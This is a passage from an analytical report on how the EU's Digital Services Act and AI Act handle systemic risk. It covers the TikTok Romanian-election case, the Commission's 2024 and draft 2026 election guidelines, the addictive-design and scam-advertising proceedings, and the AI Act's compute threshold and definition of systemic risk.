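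The Commission can decide its case without settling this argument, because Articles 34 and 35 concern whether TikTok assessed foreseeable risks and took effective measures against them. A platform could break or meet that duty whether or not anyone manipulated the election. Regnier similarly said that the Commission's aim was not to determine who should win. The Romanian court, by contrast, had to decide whether the vote could stand, and it did so 12 days after the first round. The Commission was still gathering evidence after almost 22 months. Albert described these as two speeds of enforcement, a slow and methodical analysis of risk and a "fast, politically charged scramble" after a crisis.

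### Germany and Poland

Romania was an extreme case. In a review for the DSA Observatory, *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, Luise Quaritsch of the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, compared it with two elections that were not annulled, the German federal election of February 2025 and the Polish presidential election of May 2025. Quaritsch found that observers had reported similar problems in all three countries.

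In Germany, relevant profiles reportedly lacked election labels, and some political advertisements on Facebook contained false claims or hate speech. Observers also suspected that X's algorithm favoured some candidates. In Poland, people tried to impersonate candidates, and TikTok videos alleging election fraud drew millions of views. A foreign campaign also seems to have bought advertisements on Facebook.

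The companies wrote in their risk assessments that they had effective measures against most of these problems, but journalists and civil society groups often found otherwise. Quaritsch cautioned that a missed fake account does not prove that a platform's measures were legally inadequate, since every large platform will miss some. Neither the DSA nor the Commission's guidelines contain an operational benchmark for how good the measures must be in an election.

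A benchmark would need a number and a common way of measuring it. Suppose one platform takes down fake candidate profiles within a median of four hours during a campaign, and another takes 40 hours. The Commission could reasonably ask the slower company to explain itself, but only if both measured from the same point and searched for fakes equally hard. A company that searches less carefully finds fewer fakes and may appear to do better.

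Unequal reach is an even harder problem. Quaritsch found that researchers and civil society groups had complained in all three elections that platforms showed some candidates to far more people than others. The DSA does not oblige platforms to give candidates balanced reach, and the companies mostly answered by describing their measures against fake engagement. If one compared each candidate's share of views with their share in the polls, Georgescu would probably have stood out, but so would any newcomer who was good at making videos. The problem may also have grown since October 2025, when Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertising, because candidates whom the algorithms show to few people can no longer buy reach there.

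When Quaritsch wrote, the Commission had open proceedings on elections and civic discourse against TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram, and had not published a decision in any of them. She thought a first decision would be valuable largely because it would set a benchmark. She also doubted that a cooperative system could work with companies that refuse to cooperate. X kept rejecting researchers' requests for election data even after losing in court and being fined €40 million, and the Trump administration was threatening trade retaliation if there were further penalties.

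### What the Commission asked for in 2024

The European Commission published the *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April, a few weeks before the European Parliament elections. They are recommendations under Article 35(3), so a company may choose other measures if it can show that they meet the article's standard.

The Commission recommends that, before a vote, each platform set up a team for that election with people who know the country and its language. The platform should direct users to official information on how to vote, support fact-checkers and media literacy projects, and label official accounts. It should also let influencers declare that a post is paid political advertising. Its recommender systems should offer users real choices and make posts that fact-checkers have found false less prominent. Seven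 months after publishing these recommendations, the Commission suspected TikTok of weaknesses in Romania that several of them address.

During the election period, the guidelines focus more on incidents that could significantly affect the outcome or turnout. The Commission wants platforms to have a response procedure that involves senior managers and that staff have rehearsed. It suggests using offices around the world so that staff are always available, and exchanging information quickly with other platforms, since a campaign that one service blocks can move to another.

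After the vote, each company should review how well its measures worked and publish a version of the review. The Commission lists what the full report should contain, including how fast the company responded to users' complaints, how far the offending posts had spread and how many violations it found. It asks for the distribution of response times as well as the average, which matters because an average of three hours can hide one forged recording that stayed up for the whole last day.

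These lists come closest to a benchmark, but companies set their own targets, with no minimum figure to meet. The Commission tells companies to design performance measures that are specific, measurable and time-bound, and to test design changes by showing different versions to different groups of users.

A separate part of the guidelines covers generative AI and distinguishes services that people use to create content from services that spread it. For the first group, the Commission recommends watermarks or similar marks, warnings that the system may be wrong, and answers that draw on and name official sources, such as the electoral authority for poll closing times. Before release, companies should have testers try to make the system fail on election questions, and afterwards they should keep monitoring the accuracy of its answers. For services that spread content, the Commission mainly recommends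 labelling realistic fakes clearly and making sure the labels stay on when users share them. It also recommends protecting parody and satire.

### The draft revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision of the guidelines and took comments until 23 November. *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* (European Commission) attributes the revision to new technology, more sophisticated manipulation and a request for a quick update from the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) said after its meeting on 19 November that it expected the Commission to adopt the text before the end of the year. As of early December it is still a draft, and details may change.

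The Commission lists five main changes. Some go well beyond the 2024 text and others mostly tighten it.

| Subject | Guidelines of 2024 | Draft of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Detect and disrupt fake accounts in good time; share information with other platforms | Detect coordinated fake behaviour early and dismantle the networks behind it |
| Recommender systems | Assess them regularly; make proven falsehoods less prominent | Assess suspicious trends before they go viral; test for manipulation before every national election; record all changes in the six months before a vote |
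| AI-generated content | Label deepfakes and keep the label when users share them | Keep those labels; quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Candidates | Act against impersonation; show that moderation treats candidates equally | Give candidates dedicated channels to the platform; deal swiftly with threats, harassment and impersonation |
| Reporting | Review the election afterwards, with no fixed deadline | Report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days; publish a version |

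The changes on recommender systems address the Romanian case most directly. If TikTok had kept such a record of changes to its feed in 2024, the Commission could have checked whether one coincided with Georgescu's rise. Judging whether a trend is "suspicious" before it goes viral will be difficult, because a bought surge looks much like a real one in its first hours. Slowing a genuine outsider's videos would itself distort the election. The Commission describes the guidelines as content-neutral and says they do not ask platforms to delete lawful posts, so companies will presumably have to look at the accounts involved rather than what the videos say.

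The EU has 27 member states, and most hold parliamentary elections every four or five years, which makes around six a year before counting presidential votes. If platforms kept a record for the six months before each election, about three of these periods would be running at any time on average. A company that runs one recommender system for the whole EU would in practice have to keep its record almost continuously. That could help researchers who study slow changes, even though the Commission proposed the record for campaigns.

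The new AI safeguards on the Commission's list concern deepfakes. None of the five changes deals with voters who ask an AI assistant which party to choose, although far more people use assistants now than in 2024.

### Why elections suit the duty

Risks to elections are easier to assess than risks to most public debate. Elections have a date, so a company knows when to add staff and when to evaluate its measures. Moderators can check some claims about an election, such as the polling day, against an official source. Because elections recur, a company with records of 20 campaigns can estimate how often impersonation happens and see whether a new measure reduces it. This fits the scoring methods that companies already use.

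National law also provides a legal standard, separate from the DSA, that a court can apply. It sets out who may stand, who may pay for a campaign and what makes a vote invalid. In Romania the court annulled the result and people voted again. National law therefore provided a remedy, though it was expensive and cancelled the votes of everybody who had chosen a candidate in good faith.

Even with these advantages, the Commission has not yet shown that it can finish a case. The meaning of "election" is clear, so the delay seems to come from the difficulty of establishing what happened inside a platform and from the lack of a benchmark for how much diligence is enough. Both problems would be greater for a harm with no fixed date, such as gradual loss of human control.

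### The years between votes

The 2024 guidelines contain little on periods outside elections. In one sentence on their scope, the Commission says that companies "may consider" keeping measures in place "to protect public debate outside of electoral processes", taking into account the effect on fundamental rights. It also notes that teams and extra procedures may be necessary only around a particular election, and recommends that measures start at least one to six months before an election period and continue for at least a month afterwards.

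In a country with an election every four years and a one-month campaign, the longer version of the timetable covers eight months out of 48, and the shorter version covers three. Local, European and presidential votes in between would add to these totals, but a company could still follow the timetable and have no special measures in place for most of the cycle.

A few recommendations could apply all year round. The Commission encourages companies to consult independent studies of media freedom and pluralism, such as the Media Pluralism Monitor, which can reveal gradual decline. It also wants them to assess their recommender systems regularly and to monitor continually how accurately their AI systems answer election questions. This last recommendation comes closest to addressing how people now use assistants, but it covers only whether answers are correct. A company would meet it in full even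 if half the electorate asked its assistant about every party's programme, as long as every answer was accurate. The guidelines have no measure for whether citizens rely too heavily on one source.

The draft's main additions are tied to elections: a test before each national vote, a record for six months and a report after 30 days. As the Commission summarises them, they add no duty for the period between elections.

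### The four questions

A network of bought accounts that promotes a candidate is clearly a risk to electoral processes. The term "electoral processes" is a poorer fit for a gradual loss of human control, which could happen even if every platform followed both versions of the guidelines. Only the term "civic discourse" might cover part of that loss, and the Commission has not written comparable guidelines on it.

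The guidelines tie almost every recommendation to a vote, although Articles 34 and 35 do not require an event. This makes the duty easier to enforce, but it also encourages companies to treat years without elections as free of risk.

The harm in the Romanian case is easier to trace to one provider than in most cases, but it has been only partly traced. The videos were on TikTok, but it remains uncertain who paid and how much influence real users had. The Commission can still proceed because the duty concerns TikTok's own diligence, not the election result. In principle that would help with slow harms too, since a company could be at fault for never examining its share of a wider change. The Commission would first have to say what a diligent company should have examined, and after nearly two years it has not done so publicly even for elections.

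Besides fining TikTok, the Commission could require more moderators who read Romanian, stricter checks on paid influencers, or tests of the feed before each vote. It could not cancel the election. Romania's Constitutional Court had that power, and it ordered the election to be rerun from the start. A country that had gradually handed over its decisions to AI systems, across several governments and many suppliers, would have no clear starting point to return to.

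## Proceedings over addictive design and scam advertising

The Commission has made more progress on some harms that build up over months of ordinary use than on the Romanian election. In 2026 it accused TikTok of designing its app so that people find it hard to stop watching, and Meta of failing to control scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Neither accusation depends on a triggering event, but both are still preliminary.

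### From preliminary finding to decision

In a preliminary finding, the Commission tells a company which rules it appears to have broken and why. The finding is not binding. The company can read the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. Only a non-compliance decision establishes a breach and allows the Commission to fine the company for it, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

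Some preliminary findings never lead to a decision. EUalive's *EU accuses TikTok of pushing users into harmful ‘rabbit holes’* reports that the Commission objected to TikTok's public archive of advertisements in May 2025. The Commission closed that part of the case in December, after TikTok offered binding commitments.

At this stage, the Commission issues a press release first and publishes its findings only after removing confidential passages, so outsiders have to judge these cases largely from the Commission's summaries and what officials told journalists. The full text of the February 2026 findings against TikTok was still unpublished a month later, according to *Just One More Video…* (Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt, Verfassungsblog, 2026).

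### TikTok's addictive design

The European Commission opened proceedings in February 2024 against TikTok, which has about 170 million users in the EU, and issued preliminary findings on its addictive design on 6 February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it named infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. It argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts their brains into "autopilot mode". It cited research showing that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

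The Commission criticised TikTok's risk assessment partly for disregarding important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, both of which an app can easily record. The omission matters because, as Verfassungsblog reported, an EU spokesperson had described TikTok as by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds.

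The Commission also doubted TikTok's safeguards because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parental controls demand time and skill from parents. It drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal documents and data, and answers to formal questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system.

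The press release cited no legal provisions. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt connected the case to Articles 34 and 35, on grounds of both fundamental rights and well-being, and to Article 28, which protects minors on platforms of any size. The July 2025 guidelines on Article 28 already advise platforms to turn autoplay off by default for minors and not to expose them to endless scrolling. They also encourage platforms to apply such measures to all users, and the February findings concern vulnerable adults as well as minors.

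TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge them by every available means. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said in Lexology's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings* that the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. There is no sharp line between an app that people enjoy and one that they can't put down, but the Commission's indicators help to distinguish them. For example, a child repeatedly opening an app at three in the morning is better evidence of compulsion than an adult watching for two hours after dinner.

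### The "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on what TikTok's main feed recommends. The Commission explained in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more the algorithm recommends similar ones. If a teenager lingers on a video about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. The Commission called the result a "rabbit hole" and said it can damage mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image.

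Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). A single "what I eat in a day" clip looks harmless, but officials argued that watching hundreds or thousands of such clips in a row can harm someone.

The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said the tests had not needed access to the exact algorithm. The officials kept their methods secret so that platforms could not game them. That is understandable, but outsiders cannot tell how the investigators chose the videos, which are a tiny sample of what TikTok shows.

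According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. TikTok grouped this risk with extended use, social comparison and, for minors, dangerous challenges in a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", and scored them together. It rated the category medium-high in severity and "likely" in probability, and rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium. These combined scores cannot show whether rabbit holes have become more or less common.

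Isola found a similar gap in the evidence that the safeguards work. TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok did not say how much repetition it tolerates. To support its medium score, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the removals don't show whether users still get a series of similar ones.

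The Commission preliminarily found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", Euronews reported.

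Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommender system, and that they were looking at other platforms too. In September the Commission had also proposed a KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. With such a rule, the Commission would not have to prove harm one platform at a time.

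### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The preliminary findings against Meta followed on 3 December 2026, in proceedings the Commission had opened in April 2024. Scammers place advertisements with AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who seem to have made money from an investment. People who click usually reach a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), there were millions of deceptive advertisements, which appeared on users' screens in the EU billions of times.

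The Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity or probability of this risk, or sufficiently examined tactics that scammers use repeatedly. Companies choose their own methods for scoring risks, and the Commission has now challenged Meta's scoring.

The Commission also relied on Meta's past reports. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk "remained largely unchanged" over its first four annual assessments of the two services. The Commission took this as evidence that Meta had failed to learn from experience. For example, Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report them.

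This way of using the reports could work for slow harms in general, because four yearly assessments can reveal a lack of progress that no single one would. But a risk may stay level despite a lot of work, since scammers adapt and a company may have to do more each year just to keep up. The method also rewards vagueness, because a company that never measures a risk leaves no record of failing to reduce it.

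Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. In the past year it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and 159 million advertisements, according to its statement in ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). These removals don't show how many scam ads people still saw, which is what the Commission's impressions figure measures, and both figures could rise in the same year.

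The Commission wants Meta to verify who is behind advertisements, make it easy to report suspected scams in bulk, train its reviewers and share warning signs with outside partners such as banks. It also wants Meta to use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomed the findings but said the problem affected several large platforms. The Commission could act against Meta without first dealing with the others.

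### Which cases have ended in a decision

The Commission has announced two final decisions based on the duties in Articles 34 and 35, which fined AliExpress and Temu, and both concern illegal goods. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for inadequately assessing how illegal products could harm consumers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). On 26 October it accepted Temu's plan to fix this. Temu must now analyse the risks of its own marketplace, use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce them, and examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

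In a separate preliminary finding of 17 November, the Commission objected to Temu's safeguards, for instance because Temu requires test reports for only a very small share of products and often does not check them (The Brussels Times, *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products*, 2026). The Commission had punished Temu for a poor assessment before it ruled on the safeguards, so in principle it could fine a company that never examined a slow harm without first deciding what the company should have done about it.

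In December 2025 the Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, fining X €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, its deficient advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers data. The decision rested on Articles 25, 39 and 40, so the Commission did not have to show that X had misjudged a systemic risk.

The table lists these cases and the Romanian one under the area of Article 34 that each seems to fit best. It leaves out the case over Grok on X.

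| Company | Subject | Area of Article 34 | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | Illegal goods | (a) illegal content | Final, €550 million fine |
| Temu | Illegal goods | (a) illegal content | Final on assessment, €200 million fine; preliminary on mitigation |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | (a) illegal content | Preliminary |
| TikTok | Addictive design | (b) fundamental rights and (d) well-being | Preliminary |
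| TikTok | "For You" feed | (d) well-being | Preliminary |
| TikTok | Romanian election | (c) civic discourse and elections | Open, no finding announced |

Illegal goods are easier to assess because other laws already define what is illegal. The Commission can buy sample toys, for example, and count how many fail the safety rules. It needed psychiatrists and a body of research to assess effects on well-being. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the companies' willingness to cooperate probably matters too.

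A case over addictive design can end quickly if the feature is new. In August 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU. The programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, and TikTok could drop it and keep the rest of its service. Infinite scroll and the personalised feed are much more central to the product.

### Harm to individuals and harm to public debate

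EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the February findings as a first clear signal that "engagement-driven design can constitute a systemic risk". If the Commission confirms its findings and the courts uphold them, a company could be liable for showing people lawful material through a product that works as intended, and no one would have to identify when the harm occurred. This would remove one of the main obstacles to using the DSA against slow changes in public debate.

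But the Commission could start from harm to individuals in each of these cases. A girl who watches 300 dieting videos in a month may be worse off whether or not anyone else watches them, and a pensioner who pays a fake broker loses the money even if no one else is fooled. The total harm is the sum of these individual harms, which hours of use or numbers of impressions roughly measure.

Harm to public debate does not always add up like this. Suppose ten political views circulate in a town of 1,000 people, and each resident's feed regularly shows two of them. If the pairs differ between residents, all ten views stay in circulation and neighbours can hear the others from each other. If every feed shows the same two, the town loses the other eight, but each resident still sees two, so a regulator who examined residents one by one would find no change.

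To prove harm to civic discourse, the Commission would therefore need measurements of the whole population as well as of single users, such as how many sources supply most of the political news people see. Companies would have to take these measurements the same way every year, as with the record the Commission used against Meta. The metrics the Commission requires from Temu suggest that it could demand such figures, at least after a breach.

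It would also need some agreement on what counts as damage. Psychiatrists disagree about where heavy use becomes compulsive, but they can draw on patients, symptoms and decades of research. Nobody has a comparable test for the health of a public debate, and an official who wrote one would face Griffin's objection that every such list is political. The Commission could at least publish its indicators in guidelines before accusing anyone of ignoring them, so that companies and critics could contest them first.

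Causation is a harder problem, though platforms can often measure the effect of a design by withholding it from some users. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The case shows the ethical problem with withholding a safeguard, but also that a company can compare people with and without one.

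The comparison would probably understate effects on public debate, because a change in the debate also reaches people in the control group, who talk to everyone else, read the same newspapers and live under the same government. A platform would have to vary its design between whole regions or countries and wait for the effects to appear. The EU's many languages would help, since debates in Finnish and Portuguese barely overlap. But few governments would welcome a company experimenting on their country's politics, and elections, wars and recessions would make the results harder to interpret.

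The Commission does not have to prove that debate has already declined, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects. It could follow the February case and fault a company for ignoring indicators it could easily have recorded. That would be much easier than proving the harm, and a realistic first step. The Commission would still have to persuade a court that the indicators measure something bad.

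### The four questions

On the Commission's reading, the wording covers harm that accumulates from lawful, individually trivial material. No court has yet confirmed this for well-being. The test is, if anything, easier to meet for civic discourse, where the effects need not be "serious". In its findings, the Commission does not extend this reading to losses of influence that occur outside public debate, such as a shrinking share of income from work.

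The Commission did not need to show that a specific event had occurred in any of the three cases, and it has not set a numerical threshold, such as how many similar videos make a rabbit hole. It did need something to count, and it had minutes of use at night and advertising impressions because the companies' systems can log them. No system logs whether citizens still form their own opinions.

The harm was fairly easy to trace, because TikTok chose every video in the feed and Meta carried every advertisement. Other platforms may do the same, but each video or advertisement is shown by one company, so the Commission can judge each company's share separately. If people consult five AI assistants about politics, the Commission could likewise count the hours spent on each, but it would be harder to divide up the effect, which might come from the five giving similar answers.

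As a remedy, the Commission is prepared to ask for changes to a product's basic design. Its main request for the "For You" feed is that it follow what users say they want, not how long they watch. This suits people whose behaviour departs from their wishes, but it offers less against a gradual loss of control to which people do not object. Someone who lets an assistant choose their political party may sincerely say they prefer it that way, and *Memetic Capture* warns that AI may have helped to form that preference. A feed or an assistant that followed their stated wishes would then give them more of the same.

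## How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The DSA lists four areas of risk but never defines "systemic risk". The AI Act, adopted two years later, defines it in Article 3(65). The definition makes it clearer what a provider must look for, but it also gives the provider more grounds for leaving a risk out. The duties apply only to a small group of models, so their reach depends on which models are in the group and which of their risks count.

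### The definition, element by element

The term governs the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which sets the duties of top-tier providers. To count as systemic, a risk must meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so widely or because they cause, or could reasonably be expected to cause, harm to public health, to safety or security, to fundamental rights or to "the society as a whole".
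- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Under the market condition, negative effects on rights or society count only as causes of an impact on the market. Reach can also cause that impact, so a very widely used model could meet the condition before anybody has shown a negative effect. A slow harm would easily meet the value-chain condition. For example, if a hundred software firms build drafting tools for town councils on one model, any slant in that model reaches all the councils.

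Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act separately defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Like the platforms' own scoring, this makes harms without past cases easier to underrate. A provider that estimates the probability as near zero can rate the whole risk near zero, and the definition includes no method for checking the estimate.

Two duties in Article 55 are most relevant to slow harms. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources.

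The duty to assess covers risks from a model's use as well as its development and release. This helps with slow harms, because a habit that spreads among users comes from use rather than a fault. Tests before release are unlikely to reveal such a habit, and incident reporting applies only once an incident has occurred. Unlike the DSA, Article 55 does not require the assessment to be repeated every year.

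### Which models fall into the top tier

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's annotated copy of the text, reproduces the rules on classification. They work as follows:

1. The provider adds up the computation that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Above 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
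2. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they can usually tell before the training ends.
3. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the top tier.
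4. The Commission can also designate a model itself, even one below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models.
5. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons.

The presumption allows a model to be classified as having systemic risk without testing its capabilities. A model below the threshold also belongs in this category if benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, but someone has to run the tests and decide what score is high enough.

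The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). These are the number of parameters (the internal values that a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation used for training, the types of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the internal market and the number of registered end-users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but there is no equivalent figure for end-users. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a critique of the whole category, notes that it is unclear whether a model must meet all the criteria or only some, and how much weight each should have.

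### A model above the line and a popular one below it

Engineers estimate that training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Two hypothetical models, a specialist tool for research laboratories and a cheap office assistant, are both trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| | Research model | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
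| Parameters | 300 billion | 20 billion |
| Training computation | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Registered business users in the EU | 40 | 25,000 |
| Registered end-users in the EU | 2,000 | 30 million |
| Starting position | Top tier by presumption | Outside the top tier |

The provider of the research model must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55, although hardly anybody uses the model. The office assistant is below the AI Act's threshold by more than a factor of five. Its provider has to document the model and respect copyright, but has no duty to assess systemic risks, even if millions of people ask the assistant which party to vote for. With 30 million users, the assistant would also fall short of the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

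The Commission could try to designate the assistant, since its 25,000 business users are well above the figure in Annex XIII. Recital 111 supports this, because it allows a model to count as systemic either for its capabilities or for its "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 together with the definition in Article 3(65) and conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary, though not sufficient, for a model to be classified as systemic. On that reading, popularity alone would not be enough. The Commission has an arguable case based on the words "or an impact" in Article 51, but it would have to identify a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which the assistant may not have.

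How the assistant was made could also matter. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The provider must then also take into account the computation that went into the larger model, according to a law firm's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). An assistant distilled from the research model might therefore exceed the threshold after all.

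### The guidelines, and whether the line has moved

A model must be "general-purpose" before any of this applies. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set the threshold for this at 10²³ operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. At that time, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that had used that much computation and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Carey put the number of models above 10²⁵ operations at around 25.

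The language test excludes some powerful models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of protein-design models that took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, so legislators seem to have had such models in mind. But ESM3 doesn't work in human language, so the guidelines exclude it before the question of systemic risk comes up. The test doesn't exclude chat assistants, because they produce language.

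According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as its provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A firm that adapts a large model for parliamentary offices will normally use far less, so the duty to assess systemic risks stays with the company that trained the model.

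The 10²⁵ threshold had not changed by early December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed much of the Act but not Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51, 52 and 55. Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act (a measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure) when technology makes this necessary. The Commission does not seem to have done so. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, shows no change to the threshold. The Commission also appears not to have revised its guidelines since first publishing them.

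The frontier, however, has moved. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Mistral 2 Large as examples of models above the threshold, but newer models have since overtaken all three. Carey cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If the frontier were at 10²⁵ today, then at the lower rate it would be 64 times higher in three years. The Act would still presume that a new model trained with 10²⁵ matches "the most advanced" ones. The fixed threshold and the relative definition will therefore diverge unless the Commission keeps adjusting the threshold.

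### What "specific" means

The condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities narrows the definition most. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read that condition.

The strictest reading is that the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can already help with cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination.

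On a more moderate reading, a risk counts if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose an older model gives a novice a one-in-a-million chance of making a chemical weapon, and a new one raises this to one in ten thousand. That risk is a hundred times greater, so it counts as specific to the new model. If both models are equally likely to invent a court judgment, that risk does not count, however much damage the invented judgments do.

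Under the broadest reading, a risk can be systemic if it comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models have it too. The ability to produce fluent text would be enough, so hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and large-scale discrimination could both count as systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the moderate reading, which concerns the level of risk, prevails. It fits Article 3(2), under which risk is a matter of degree, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities. The generous reading fits badly with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computation. The Commission's guidelines also define high-impact capabilities as abilities that set the most advanced models apart, which would exclude ordinary text generation.

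This seems right as a reading of the text, but the Act sets no baseline for the comparison. A new model raises almost every risk compared with a model from five years ago, but may raise very few compared with one from six months ago. This is a particular problem for slow harms, because a provider that chooses a recent baseline each time could find that no single release makes a significant difference, although ten releases together have changed a great deal.

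Oddly, the definition may also exclude hallucinations, because they become less frequent as models improve and so look less specific to the best ones. Hacker and colleagues cite one study that found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. But people may be more inclined to believe and act on a false answer from a model that writes convincingly and seems to cite sources. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" by which hallucinations might qualify as a systemic risk.

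They are more confident about discrimination, although they find mixed evidence on whether larger models are more biased. They argue that bias in the most advanced models does more damage because people use those models for more purposes and trust them more. But if wide use can make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, the condition no longer has much to do with capabilities, and a popular model of modest ability would pose the same risk.

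Gradual loss of human control also includes some risks that grow with a model's capabilities and others that may not. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments to replace people as AI becomes able to do more of their work, so the most advanced models should increase that part of the risk. A ministry may still need lawyers when its software can only summarise, but stop needing them when the software can draft a whole bill. Reliance on assistants for political opinions is different, since a less advanced model can already tell someone how to vote. A provider could argue that its best model adds no more to this part of the risk than an old one does.

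### The market test

Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the Union market. They think this suits the concept's origins in finance better than it suits AI, which affects political life and social relations as well as trade. Damage to public debate, for example, may be serious without showing up in economic figures.

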